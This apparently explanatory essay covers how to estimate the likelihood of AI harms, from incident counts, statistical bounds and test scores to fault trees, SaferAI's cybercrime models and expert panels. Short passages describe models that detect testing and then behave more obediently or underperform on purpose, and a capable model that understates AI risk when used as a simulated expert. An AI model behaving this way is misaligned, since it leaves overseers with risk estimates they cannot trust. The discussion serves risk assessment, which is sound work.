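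Perset and colleagues propose a common form for reporting incidents, with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. If countries adopted it, their counts would be easier to compare, though still incomplete. According to a slide from NIST, the US standards agency, most incidents of harm from AI go unreported.

Even within one database, the incident count for a given year can change. TechRound (2026) reports 346 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, while Globaia reports 362, citing Stanford's AI Index. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) explains that the database keeps adding incidents to past years. Anyone who quotes a count should therefore give the date they looked it up.

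### From a count to a rate

An assessor turns a count of incidents into a rate by dividing it by the exposure, the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened. Suppose a database lists 40 harmful errors in 2025 and 80 in 2026 by AI systems that write up doctors' notes. If doctors used these systems for 10 million consultations in 2025 and 40 million in 2026, the rate halved from four errors per million consultations to two, even though the count doubled.

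The denominator is usually missing because only the companies that run AI systems know how often people use them. OpenAI could report the share of ChatGPT users with signs of a mental health crisis because it knew both how many users showed those signs and how many users it had in total. An incident report can't supply the denominator, however many of the 29 criteria it covers, because the denominator consists mostly of uses in which nothing went wrong. Booth (2026) notes in TIME that reports of AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. If AI use grew faster than that, the reports would suggest that each use became safer on average.

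The OECD finds that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. But that share also depends on what else newspapers cover. It would fall if they printed more stories about AI companies' stock prices, even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

The numerator also has problems. The AI Incident Database added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, 109 in the next three months and 148 in the three after that. The final 36% rise doesn't show that incidents became more frequent, because only about a third of the first 122 incidents in the last batch are dated within those three months, and one goes back to 2020. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which has about 0.02% of the world's people. Atherton had noticed reports of faked videos around an election there and then searched the local press for earlier cases. He warns against treating such clusters as measures of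 how often harm occurs.

Journalists also prefer to cover some harms over others. According to MIT, systems that generate video, voice or images account for about half of reported incidents. A faked video of a president is public and easy to illustrate, but when an algorithm wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person may never find out that an algorithm was involved.

Errors in attributing harm to AI can make the incident count too high or too low. Atherton's list includes a case in which someone reportedly asked ChatGPT about hiding a body, both before and after two students were killed in Florida. The killings might well have happened without ChatGPT, in which case they fail the test of causation that Hoffmann and Frase proposed, and including them makes the count too high. Fraud that uses AI but isn't recognised as doing so makes the count too low.

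These records can prove that a harm occurs and set a rough minimum for how often. To estimate a rate, an assessor does better with a narrower population in which the harm is hard to hide. The hospital group's base rate of 20 shutdowns in 1,000 hospital-years is usable because someone can list all 200 groups, and a two-day shutdown of patient records rarely stays secret.

### What a quiet record proves

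Many of the most severe harms have no incidents to count. For example, no AI system has killed a million people in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Statisticians have a standard way to work out how reassuring that record should be.

Suppose the disaster has the same probability, p, every year, and that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through n years without it is (1 − p)^n. As p rises this chance falls, and at some point it reaches 5%. Any higher value of p would make the quiet record a surprise of less than one in twenty, so statisticians conventionally rule it out. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the yearly probability:

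p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Years without the event | Upper bound on the yearly probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

The 53% is the highest annual risk that four years without such an event fail to rule out, not an estimate of the risk, which may be tiny. Even if the risk were 50% each year, there would be about a 6% chance of four years without an event, the same as the chance of a coin landing tails four times in a row.

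The quiet record therefore does little to settle the dispute over Hubinger's 10%. At a steady 1.05% a year, his figure gives a 96% chance of four quiet years, which is close to the 100% that someone who thinks the risk is zero would have predicted.

The bound becomes informative when there are many separate trials. If the 200 hospital groups had gone five years without a shutdown, the 1,000 hospital-years would put the upper bound at about 0.3% a year. (When n is large, dividing 3 by n is accurate enough.) But the groups must be separate. If all of them used the same records software, one flaw could shut them all down together, and the 1,000 hospital-years would be little more informative than five years of experience with that software. For a disaster that would affect the whole world, there is only one trial a year.

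The formula also assumes a constant rate, and rapid AI progress breaks that assumption, because the models of 2023 could do much less than those of 2026. Suppose the risk was 1% in 2023 and has doubled every year. The chance of four quiet years would still have been about 86%, yet the risk for 2027 would be 16%. If safeguards improve faster than the models do, the formula can instead overstate the risk. No formula based on quiet years can show whether a probability for an unprecedented event means anything.

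### From small losses to large ones

Insurers often have to price insurance against disasters bigger than any they have seen. One method is to count the losses above several sizes, see how quickly the count falls as the size rises, and extend that pattern to larger losses.

Suppose that in one year AI-enabled crime in some country causes 1,000 losses above $100,000, 100 above $1 million and 10 above $10 million. Losses become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size. If that pattern continued for four more tenfold increases, losses above $100 billion would occur on average once in a thousand years. Statisticians call this pattern a power law, and earthquakes follow one closely, becoming about ten times rarer with each extra point of magnitude.

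The estimate is very sensitive to this factor. With only one year of data and ten losses in the top group, the true factor could easily be 8 or 12 instead of 10. A factor of 8 implies a $100 billion loss about every 410 years, and a factor of 12 implies one about every 2,070 years.

A more basic problem is that large losses may have different causes from small ones. A criminal with a cloned voice can take only what the victim has or can borrow, so records of such scams can't be used to estimate the chance that an AI agent disables a national power grid. Large losses can also be rarer than the pattern of small ones implies, because people fix the causes of small losses, as airlines do after near misses. Shared software can make large losses more common than the pattern implies, because it allows thousands of small failures to happen on the same day. The method works best when the causes are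 the same at every size and the data already include some fairly large losses.

Uneven reporting also distorts the slope. If newspapers cover every loss above $10 million but only a tenth of the smaller ones, the number of incidents seems to fall more slowly with the size of the loss than it really does, and the extrapolation overstates how likely the largest losses are.

AI incident databases are poorly suited to this method because many of their entries have no dollar value and people disagree about how severe the incidents are. In a pilot study reported in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts separately rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the experts' eventual consensus at least as well as the experts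 had agreed with each other, which is a low standard. Financial records such as the FBI's are a better starting point, at least for monetary losses.

### Capability tests, uplift studies and red-teaming

When a harm is too rare to count, an assessor can look for evidence that it has become possible or easier. Most of this evidence comes from tests on AI models.

A capability test measures how well a model performs a set of tasks, such as breaking into simulated computer networks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) criticizes published attempts to estimate AI risk for mostly stopping at such scores. It treats a score as an input to a risk estimate, because the score measures a source of danger rather than harm or likelihood. The score leaves out who would use the capability, against what target and by what route. It may also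 be an unclear measure of capability, since one score can reflect several different skills.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into 60% of the simulated hospital networks in a test. The hospital group's chance of a shutdown is still far below 60%. A criminal would have to choose this group, get the agent to cooperate despite its developer's safeguards, and avoid the staff who monitor the network. The attack would then have to defeat the backups for more than two days. Estimating the probability of a shutdown from the test score requires a model of all those steps. Touzet and colleagues say researchers still need to produce validated links between laboratory tests and real-world risk.

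Uplift studies assess the potential for harm more directly, by measuring how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to cause it. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to attempt a task with or without the system, then compare the results.

Such studies are expensive, so they are usually small. Suppose 4 of 40 volunteers succeed without AI and 8 of 40 succeed with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 25. The result is therefore compatible with AI being useless and with AI more than tripling the success rate, even though a headline could truthfully report that AI doubled it. The volunteers also differ from criminals, who may have years to work and more at stake, and the task has to be a harmless substitute for the real one. Even a study that finds a large uplift doesn't measure how many people want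 to cause the harm, or how many of them would be caught or give up.

In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail, for example by getting a model to give instructions that its developer has trained it to refuse. One success proves that the system can be made to fail. Unsuccessful attempts are harder to interpret, but the zero-event formula puts an upper bound on the success rate. If 300 independent attempts are all unsuccessful, that bound is about 1% per attempt. If a model with millions of users received a million such attempts, a success rate of 0.5% would produce 5,000 successes. Real attackers would succeed more often, because they can copy any method that works for one of them. Whether any of those successes leads to harm depends on what the attacker does with the answer.

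### From software flaws to attacks

Software flaws in 2026 illustrate the gap between a capability and a harm, because outsiders can count both the flaws people find and the flaws attackers use. Each published flaw gets an identifier, known as a CVE, in an international catalogue. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 in 2026 by 13 November, more than double the 48,150 that another counter, CVE.ICU, gives for all of 2025. VulnCheck says researchers found most of the new ones with the help of AI, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026).

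Attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, so a doubling in the number of flaws does not show that the danger has doubled. VulnCheck finds that this share has stayed near 1.4% this year, which comes to 1,363 flaws. It was 2.7% in the second half of 2023, according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026). The number of exploited flaws has still risen. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives 884 for the whole of 2025, so this year's total is already 54% higher with six weeks left. People can quote the steady percentage to play down the danger or the 100,000 flaws to play it up, but the 54% increase is more informative for someone who runs a computer network.

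Garrity calculated the 1.4% by dividing the number of flaws that attackers were first seen exploiting in a period by the number published in that period. A flaw published in 2019 and first seen exploited in 2026 counts toward the first number but not the second, so the 1.4% is also not the probability that attackers will exploit a given new flaw. The same calculation for 2025 gives about 1.8%, but CIO Dive reports VulnCheck's own figure for that year as less than 1%, presumably because VulnCheck divided different numbers.

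Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, deliberately gives no ratio between the two counts. More organisations can now issue identifiers, which raises the number of published flaws even if software is no worse. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that some issuers have been clearing backlogs and that researchers are examining open-source projects they used to ignore. The number of exploited flaws also depends on who is counting. Google's security analysts found 141 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*, while VulnCheck found 495 in the first six.

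Attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws, some of which will be listed as exploited later. Among the flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited ones in the first half of 2026, the median gap between publication and listing was 80 days. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 new flaws in the first eight months of the year, so about two-fifths of the year's total by mid-November were less than eleven weeks old.

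Garrity also checked whether flaws found with AI are more dangerous than others. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. With so few cases, the underlying share could be between about 0.7% and 2.2%. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI, Claude had produced 23,019 findings. Of these, 126 had become published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one. Garrity concludes that the danger has been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

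VulnCheck sells a service that tells customers which flaws to worry about, so it benefits if most flaws turn out not to matter. A better reason to doubt Garrity's comparison is that it covers only one way AI could help attackers. Google's analysts think hackers may get more from AI by using it to study published fixes and attack computers whose owners haven't installed them yet. Those attacks can use flaws that AI didn't discover, which wouldn't be among the 14. Counting published attack code is a poor substitute. CIO Dive reports that the number of exploits VulnCheck tracked rose 16.5% in 2025, largely because of AI-generated code, much of which did not work.

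If shutdowns rise in proportion to the number of exploited flaws, the hospital group could raise its base rate for shutdowns by any method from 2% to about 3.1%. That assumption is weak because a third of the exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 were in software for managing websites, mostly WordPress plugins, which have little to do with patient records. The group would learn more by checking its own systems. In a June 2026 directive to federal agencies, the US cybersecurity agency CISA asks whether the internet can reach the affected system, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control they would gain.

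### How tests mislead

Tests saturate, meaning that models reach the top score. If two models complete all 50 tasks in a hacking test, one may be near its limit while the other could handle much harder tasks. The assessor knows only that both are at least good enough to complete the test. A chart of such scores flattens at the top, and a careless reader may think progress has stopped.

Test results also go out of date. A score describes one model on one date, with particular tools and a particular amount of computing time. Six months later, somebody may have given the same model better tools or trained it further on the tested skill, and it can then do things it failed to do in the test. Old tests can also overestimate what newer models can do. Once the questions and answers circulate online, developers may accidentally include them in training data, and later models then score higher than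 their skills justify. By the time researchers publish an uplift study, the model its volunteers used may be several generations old.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Testers have seen models write, during a task, that the situation looks like a test. A model that detects a test of its conduct may follow the rules more strictly than in ordinary use, and one that detects a test of dangerous skills may perform below its ability. Either would make the risk look lower than it is. Touzet and colleagues doubt that laboratory observations can ever give certainty about behaviour elsewhere, because developers don't design a model's internal parts the way engineers design an aircraft's, so they can't predict from a blueprint what it will do. Testers can reduce the problem by making tests resemble real work and by comparing the results with the same model's behaviour with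 customers, but usually only the developer has records of customer use.

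## Estimating likelihood from a model of how harm happens

An assessor can estimate the chance of a real hospital shutdown from a test score by listing each step that would have to happen in between and estimating its probability. Engineers have worked this way for decades. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. That study estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure by breaking it down into smaller events that people could observe.

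### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from a harm and works back to its causes. For the hospital group, the harm is the two-day shutdown. An AI agent would have to break into the network, and the group's safeguards would have to fail. The agent could break in through a staff account or a software flaw.

The calculation depends on whether events are joined by "and" or "or". If each of the two ways in has a 6% chance of working during the year, and the two are independent, the chance that neither works is 0.94 × 0.94, or about 88%, so the chance of a break-in is about 12%. If the safeguards then fail a quarter of the time, the chance of a shutdown is 12% × 25%, or about 3%.

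An event tree starts from a trigger, here the break-in, and works forward through everything that might follow. Half the time, the staff who monitor the network stop the agent before it does much damage. Otherwise the records go down, and in half of those cases the backups restore them within two days.

| What follows a break-in | Chance | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff stop the agent | 50% | $100,000 |
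| Records go down for less than two days | 25% | $5 million |
| Records go down for more than two days | 25% | $40 million |

A break-in costs about $11.3 million on average, and nearly 90% of that comes from the long shutdowns. Assessors often combine the two trees, using a fault tree to estimate the chance of the trigger and an event tree to work out its consequences.

With a tree, someone who thinks the true figure is 10% has to say which branch is wrong, and the group can check some branches directly, for instance by testing its backups. The tree doesn't make the 3% more accurate, though, since every number in it could be a guess.

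### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, the research organisation behind Touzet and colleagues' criticism of test scores, published a method of this kind for AI in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate a risk by multiplying how often someone tries to cause the harm, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Their method has six steps:

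1. Choose scenarios. The assessors combine types of attacker, target and method, which for cybercrime gives 560 combinations. They keep a few that are plausible, common in the historical record, or likely to change because of AI.
2. Break each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
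3. Estimate the risk without AI, using base rates, past cases and a specialist's review.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do. Red-teaming, uplift studies and incident reports would all qualify, but Murray and colleagues use benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), which are cheap to repeat on each new model.
5. Estimate the uplift from those indicators. Experts consider about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimate what a parameter would be if that task were the hardest one the attackers' AI could reliably solve.
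6. Combine the estimates by repeated random sampling, which statisticians call Monte Carlo simulation.

The experts' answers form a curve that links benchmark results to each parameter. When a developer releases a new model, an assessor can run the benchmark and read the new parameter values off the curve without consulting the experts again. The curve connects test scores to real harm, which capability tests alone don't do, but the connection is expert judgement that nobody has checked by measurement. The curve also ends at the benchmark's hardest task, so it is of little use once models score near the maximum.

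The assessors must also decide how finely to divide an attack. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and more likely to match a benchmark. But a specialist who estimates the overall chance of getting into a network can allow for routes that nobody has listed, and splitting the question into four narrower ones loses that knowledge. Murray and colleagues keep dividing until an expert can estimate each step, but leave a step whole if good data exist on how often it succeeds.

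### From single numbers to ranges

Suppose that, without AI, 50 criminal groups each attempt a certain crime four times a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. That makes 200 attempts, 10 successes and $20 million in losses a year. Suppose that, with AI, 80 groups each make six attempts a year, 8% succeed, and each success costs $2.5 million. That makes 480 attempts, about 38 successes and $96 million in losses a year, so AI adds $76 million in annual losses.

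No parameter rose by more than 60%, yet the losses are 4.8 times as high. Errors multiply in the same way, so overestimating each of the four parameters by 20% roughly doubles the total.

A single figure of $96 million doesn't show this uncertainty, so the assessor replaces each number with a range. Suppose the experts are 90% sure that each parameter lies between half and double their best guess. The ranges are then 40 to 160 groups, 3 to 12 attempts, a success rate of 4% to 16%, and a cost of $1.25 million to $5 million.

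In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value from each range, with values near the best guess coming up more often, and multiplies the four together. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and sorts the results. Half of them come out above $96 million, 5% below $24 million and 5% above $384 million. (These figures assume a bell curve on a logarithmic scale for each parameter. SaferAI uses curves of a different shape, which would change the figures somewhat.)

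The range widens as more parameters become uncertain, and it widens much faster if they rise and fall together:

| Uncertain parameters | 90% range if they vary independently | 90% range if they vary together |
|---|---|---|
| One | $48 million to $192 million | $48 million to $192 million |
| Two | $36 million to $256 million | $24 million to $384 million |
| Three | $29 million to $319 million | $12 million to $768 million |
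| Four | $24 million to $384 million | $6 million to $1.5 billion |

People who do this by hand often multiply all the low values together and then all the high ones, which gives the range of $6 million to $1.5 billion in the last column. That range is too wide if the parameters are independent, because all four will rarely be at their lowest or all at their highest.

The simulated results average about $137 million, well above the middle value of $96 million, because a few very high results pull the average up. About 19% of the results are above $200 million. A regulator with a $200 million limit can use that percentage to estimate the chance of exceeding the limit. If the regulator had seen only the $96 million figure, the risk would have looked safe.

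All these ranges describe uncertainty about the average yearly loss. Losses in any one year would vary more, especially if a rare attack can do enormous damage. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own ranges and say their method therefore probably underestimates the total risk from such attacks. They recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

### What the cybercrime study found

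SaferAI and its collaborators applied the method to nine kinds of cybercrime in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They compared attackers without AI, attackers with the best AI of October 2025, and attackers with an AI that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks. The AI of October 2025 raised the expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, and an AI that could solve every task generally raised them much further. Models have improved so much since then that the third case is probably now closer to the present than the second.

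The main factor behind the increases varied by scenario. In some, AI mostly brought in more attackers, while in others it mostly made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor when attackers used the AI of October 2025. Neither amateurs nor professionals consistently benefited more from AI.

Human experts estimated the uplift in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists and asked each of the nine who took part for about 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model answer as five invented experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible answers.

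On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates compounded these gaps, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase could be more than ten times as large. If the simulated experts also underestimated quantities in the other eight scenarios, the results for those scenarios are too low. But the human experts may instead have overestimated, and nine volunteers are too few to show which group was more accurate.

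AI reduced the expected losses in two scenarios: espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time would slow down or mislead attackers who were already skilled, which is plausible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than in the estimates without AI, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. In the invented example, shrinking all four ranges to single points would cut the average by 30%, from $137 million to $96 million, without anyone becoming more optimistic. This effect could account for part of the apparent benefit, and could also have hidden some of the increase in the other scenarios.

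The study also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and recommend using the results mainly to compare risks and decide which to address first.

### Whether a reviewer notices false numbers

SaferAI also tested whether its reviews catch mistakes. The researchers gave one cybersecurity specialist a scenario with twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, along with the reasons given for them. They had raised one from 50% to 85%, raised another from 70% to 90%, and cut a third from 90% to 25%. The specialist objected to all three.

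The reviewer clearly rejected the 25%, but called the two inflated figures only "a little high" and suggested replacing the 85% with 60%. The researchers had warned him that some values might be false, so he was probably more suspicious than a reviewer would normally be. The published log covers only the three false estimates, so it doesn't show whether he also objected to genuine ones. The test is encouraging, but one reviewer and three errors are too few to establish how often reviewers miss a mistake. A reviewer could also accept a wrong estimate if the whole profession shares the misconception behind it.

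The test does support breaking a risk into steps, because a reviewer who saw only the combined figure could easily have missed the errors. The three original probabilities multiply to 31.5% and the three false ones to about 19%, since the errors partly cancel out.

### Rating in bands

Some risk modellers think that estimates like 8% are too precise for harms that have never happened. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) asks assessors to choose between broad bands instead. Each likelihood band covers a tenfold range, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The six severity levels begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalent levels for financial loss and other kinds of harm. A table converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9.

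Assessors reason in steps, working forward from what an AI system can do and backward from the harms they fear, much as with event trees and fault trees. In a simple case, they multiply the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. If those are 90%, 20% and 5%, the result is 0.9%, which is in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. An assessor who thinks misuse is only half as likely gets 0.45%, which is in the same band, so two people can agree on a rating even if they disagree on the numbers.

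The hospital shutdown, with a 3% likelihood, five deaths and $40 million in costs, would get a risk level of 4.

The bands are least useful for the risks people argue about most. The top band runs from 1 in 10 to certainty, so a 10% chance of extinction falls in the same band as an 80% chance. In the table, any likelihood of 1% or more gives a global catastrophe the maximum rating of 9. Hinton considered 10% reasonable and 1% silly, but both would produce a rating of 9.

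Wisakanto and colleagues go through a long list of capabilities, kinds of knowledge and areas of society, because they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. SaferAI instead studied nine scenarios in detail. Going through a long list makes assessors less likely to overlook a serious risk, but leaves them less time to check each estimate.

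If assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, Wisakanto and colleagues use the highest estimate instead of the average. This prevents a majority from outvoting the one person who has noticed a real danger, but it also biases the result upwards. If five assessors are independent and each is as likely to guess too high as too low, the highest guess will be too high 97% of the time. A cautious organisation may accept this bias, but it shouldn't present the result as its best estimate.

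### Having insurers price a disaster

Insurers already model disasters that haven't happened. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Carpenter proposes the same requirement for the most severe AI risks.

The main advantage of prescribing a disaster scenario is that every insurer estimates its losses from the same event. If the government describes an AI-enabled attack that disables a large cloud computing company for a week, each insurer can check which of its customers depend on that company and add up what it would owe. The government can then add up the insurers' totals. An insurer may also discover that thousands of policies it had treated as separate would all pay out at once.

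This exercise estimates severity better than likelihood, because the insurers are told to assume that the attack happens. The price of insurance would give some evidence of likelihood. If an insurer charges $8 million a year to insure against a $500 million loss, it presumably thinks the chance of having to pay is below 1.6% a year, because the premium must also cover its costs and profit.

Insurers' losses can also be much smaller than society's. If their policies exclude harm from AI, they could truthfully report that an AI disaster would cost them nothing. To estimate the full cost, a government would also have to ask about uninsured losses, which insurers know much less about.

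### How models of harm go wrong

Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps is correct only if the steps are independent or if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened. In the hospital's event tree, the monitoring and the backups each fail half the time, so both fail 25% of the time if the failures are independent. But an agent that can evade the monitoring may also be good at sabotaging backups. If the same break-ins defeat both, the safeguards fail half the time and the chance of a shutdown doubles to 6%. For alternative routes, ignoring such a link overstates the risk. If the two ways into the network always work in the same years, the chance of a break-in is 6% instead of 12%.

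Modellers know that parameters can be related, but accounting for this gets harder as a model grows. Five parameters form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten form 45. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models treat parameters as independent, which is "rarely justified" because an AI that is good at one stage of an attack is usually good at others. SaferAI deals with part of the problem by asking for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. Its simulation also takes all the values in each round from the same expert, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together. The simulation doesn't account for the likelihood that more criminals would attempt a crime if it succeeded more often.

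A model also leaves out every route to harm that its builders didn't think of. Statisticians can add a "leak" term, the probability that the harm happens in a way the model doesn't include. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they haven't found every route. If the hospital's tree gives 3% and unlisted routes add another 2%, the true figure is close to 5%. SaferAI's choice of scenarios also favours crimes that were common in the past, so it could miss attacks that only AI makes possible.

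For this reason, participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on thought that many current models might give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that a system is safe. It is also a true lower bound only if the estimates for the listed routes aren't too high, which they may be if the model leaves out improvements in defence.

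An assessor can make a disaster look unlikely just by dividing the story into more steps. If a disaster needs ten steps and the assessor gives each one a 70% chance, the disaster's overall chance is 2.8%. At 95% each, it is 60%. Many people hesitate to give 95% to anything uncertain, even when the earlier steps would make the next one almost inevitable.

Multiplying many steps can also make disaster look too likely. Someone who lists ten things that must all go right to avoid disaster, and gives each a 70% chance, gets a 2.8% chance of safety and a 97% chance of disaster. Assessors can catch this by calculating the probabilities of disaster and safety from separate lists. If the two don't add up to 100%, at least one of the lists is misleading. Assessors can also estimate the probability of the whole chain directly and investigate any large gap between that figure and the product of the steps.

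Some harms don't fit a chain of events. If AI systems gradually reduce the number of junior jobs, or give slightly worse medical advice to one group of patients, no single event triggers the harm and there is no specific moment when it occurs. SaferAI doesn't claim that its method works for bias or effects on the labour market. Wisakanto and colleagues try to include such harms by describing how small effects accumulate, or spread when many organisations use similar models. They concede that judging how a technical capability spreads harm through society is especially subjective. For many of these harms, it is simpler to forecast the change in a measured rate, such as youth unemployment.

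### Where modellers disagree

The workshop brought together 22 experts. People who developed SaferAI's method and the method of Wisakanto and colleagues helped write the resulting paper. They are therefore partly criticizing their own work, which makes their criticisms more credible.

They found no consensus on what kind of model to use. Trees are easy to read but poorly suited to causes that affect several branches. A Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors linked to it, handles these causes better. SaferAI uses a simple one to combine its estimates. But the number of probabilities required can grow exponentially as a network becomes more complex. Neither kind of model easily represents defenders responding to an attack and attackers then changing their approach. Modellers can add those responses, which means guessing more parameters, or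 keep the model simple and replace it often.

The experts also disagreed about how detailed a model should be. A detailed model can represent more of what matters, but many of the experts doubted that the available data justify the extra complexity. If an assessor has to guess 30 parameters instead of five, the model may look more scientific even though its result depends on more guesses.

The use of simulated experts was also controversial. Specialists who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons are rare and expensive, so some participants wanted to find out whether language models could replace them. Jackson and colleagues consider this circular, because the systems producing the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed. A capable model might even have an incentive to understate AI's risks.

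The hardest disagreement is over how to tell whether a model of a catastrophe is accurate. Flood modellers can compare their predictions with flood records, but collecting equivalent data for AI would require catastrophes to happen. Cybercrime allows a partial test, because losses are recorded every year. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses don't change, the modellers should re-examine their estimates. The group also hopes to predict the results of uplift studies before researchers run them. Success with ordinary cybercrime would still be weak evidence that the same modellers can estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system.

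Until better tests exist, Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models on different assumptions and comparing them. Two models' estimates of the hospital group's expected losses might differ tenfold, even if both show that better backups would prevent more losses than extra monitoring. That ranking is enough for a board deciding what to buy. A regulator deciding whether to allow an AI model's release needs to know the size of the risk, so the tenfold difference matters.

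## Estimating likelihood with an expert panel

When two models of the same harm give estimates that differ tenfold, it is often because somebody had to guess a few of the numbers. An assessor can get better guesses through expert elicitation, a formal procedure for questioning a panel of specialists. The panel can estimate single steps of a model, as SaferAI's nine cybersecurity specialists did, or the probability of the whole harm.

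An ordinary meeting is a poor way to estimate likelihood, because a senior person speaks first and the others adjust their estimates towards that person's. The agreement recorded in the minutes therefore doesn't reflect independent judgments.

### Running a panel

Suppose the hospital group wants a panel to check its estimate of a 3% chance of a two-day shutdown. It recruits a dozen people who know different parts of the problem, such as network security, hospital operations, criminal gangs and insurance claims, because twelve network engineers would probably overlook the same things. The group should also invite some people who think the risk is exaggerated, and record how many invitees decline, because people who are worried may be keener to take part.

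The organiser then trains the panel by going through the definition (an AI agent, two consecutive days, the coming twelve months) and setting practice questions with known answers. Most people find that their "90% sure" ranges miss the true answer far more than 10% of the time, and they learn to widen them.

Each expert then answers alone. In SaferAI's ransomware study, the experts gave four numbers for each question: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. Experts who choose their own confidence level tend to be less overconfident than experts who are asked for a 90% range. The organiser can convert the answers to a common confidence level. If an expert's best guess is 3%, with a range of 1% to 6% and 75% confidence, multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 90/75 gives a 90% range of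 0.6% to 6.6%.

For a quantity such as the number of attacks, that range covers the totals that somebody may eventually count. Nobody will observe the "true probability" of a one-off event, so a range around a probability can only show how far the expert thinks better evidence might move the estimate.

The organiser now shows everyone the estimates and the reasons, without names. One expert may have misunderstood the question and counted outages of any length, which is easy to fix. Another may have evidence the others lacked, such as knowing that the group's backup supplier failed twice last year. The experts then revise their estimates in private, and the organiser combines the revised estimates.

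### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method early in the Cold War. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Experts communicate only through the organiser, so a junior researcher can contradict a famous one without repercussions. In a trial that Dalkey and Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and later rounds narrowed the range greatly. Nobody found out whether the narrower range was right. Experts in a Delphi study may converge because they have learned something, or because they are uncomfortable being far from the middle.

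The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi in which experts make private estimates before and after a group discussion. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) applied it to the kind of benchmark question that SaferAI's method uses. Cybersecurity experts estimated the probability that a criminal group would successfully develop and deploy malware. The discussion was meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking. Consensus was not a goal, so the researchers combined the experts' final estimates mathematically.

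Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, concentrated on the last step. Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who demonstrate good judgement. Besides the questions of interest, each expert answers perhaps 10 or 20 questions from the same field whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below the low value, 50% below the middle and 95% below the high. If an expert with good judgement answers 20 questions, about 1 true answer should fall below the low value, 9 between low and middle, 9 between middle and high, and 1 above the high value.

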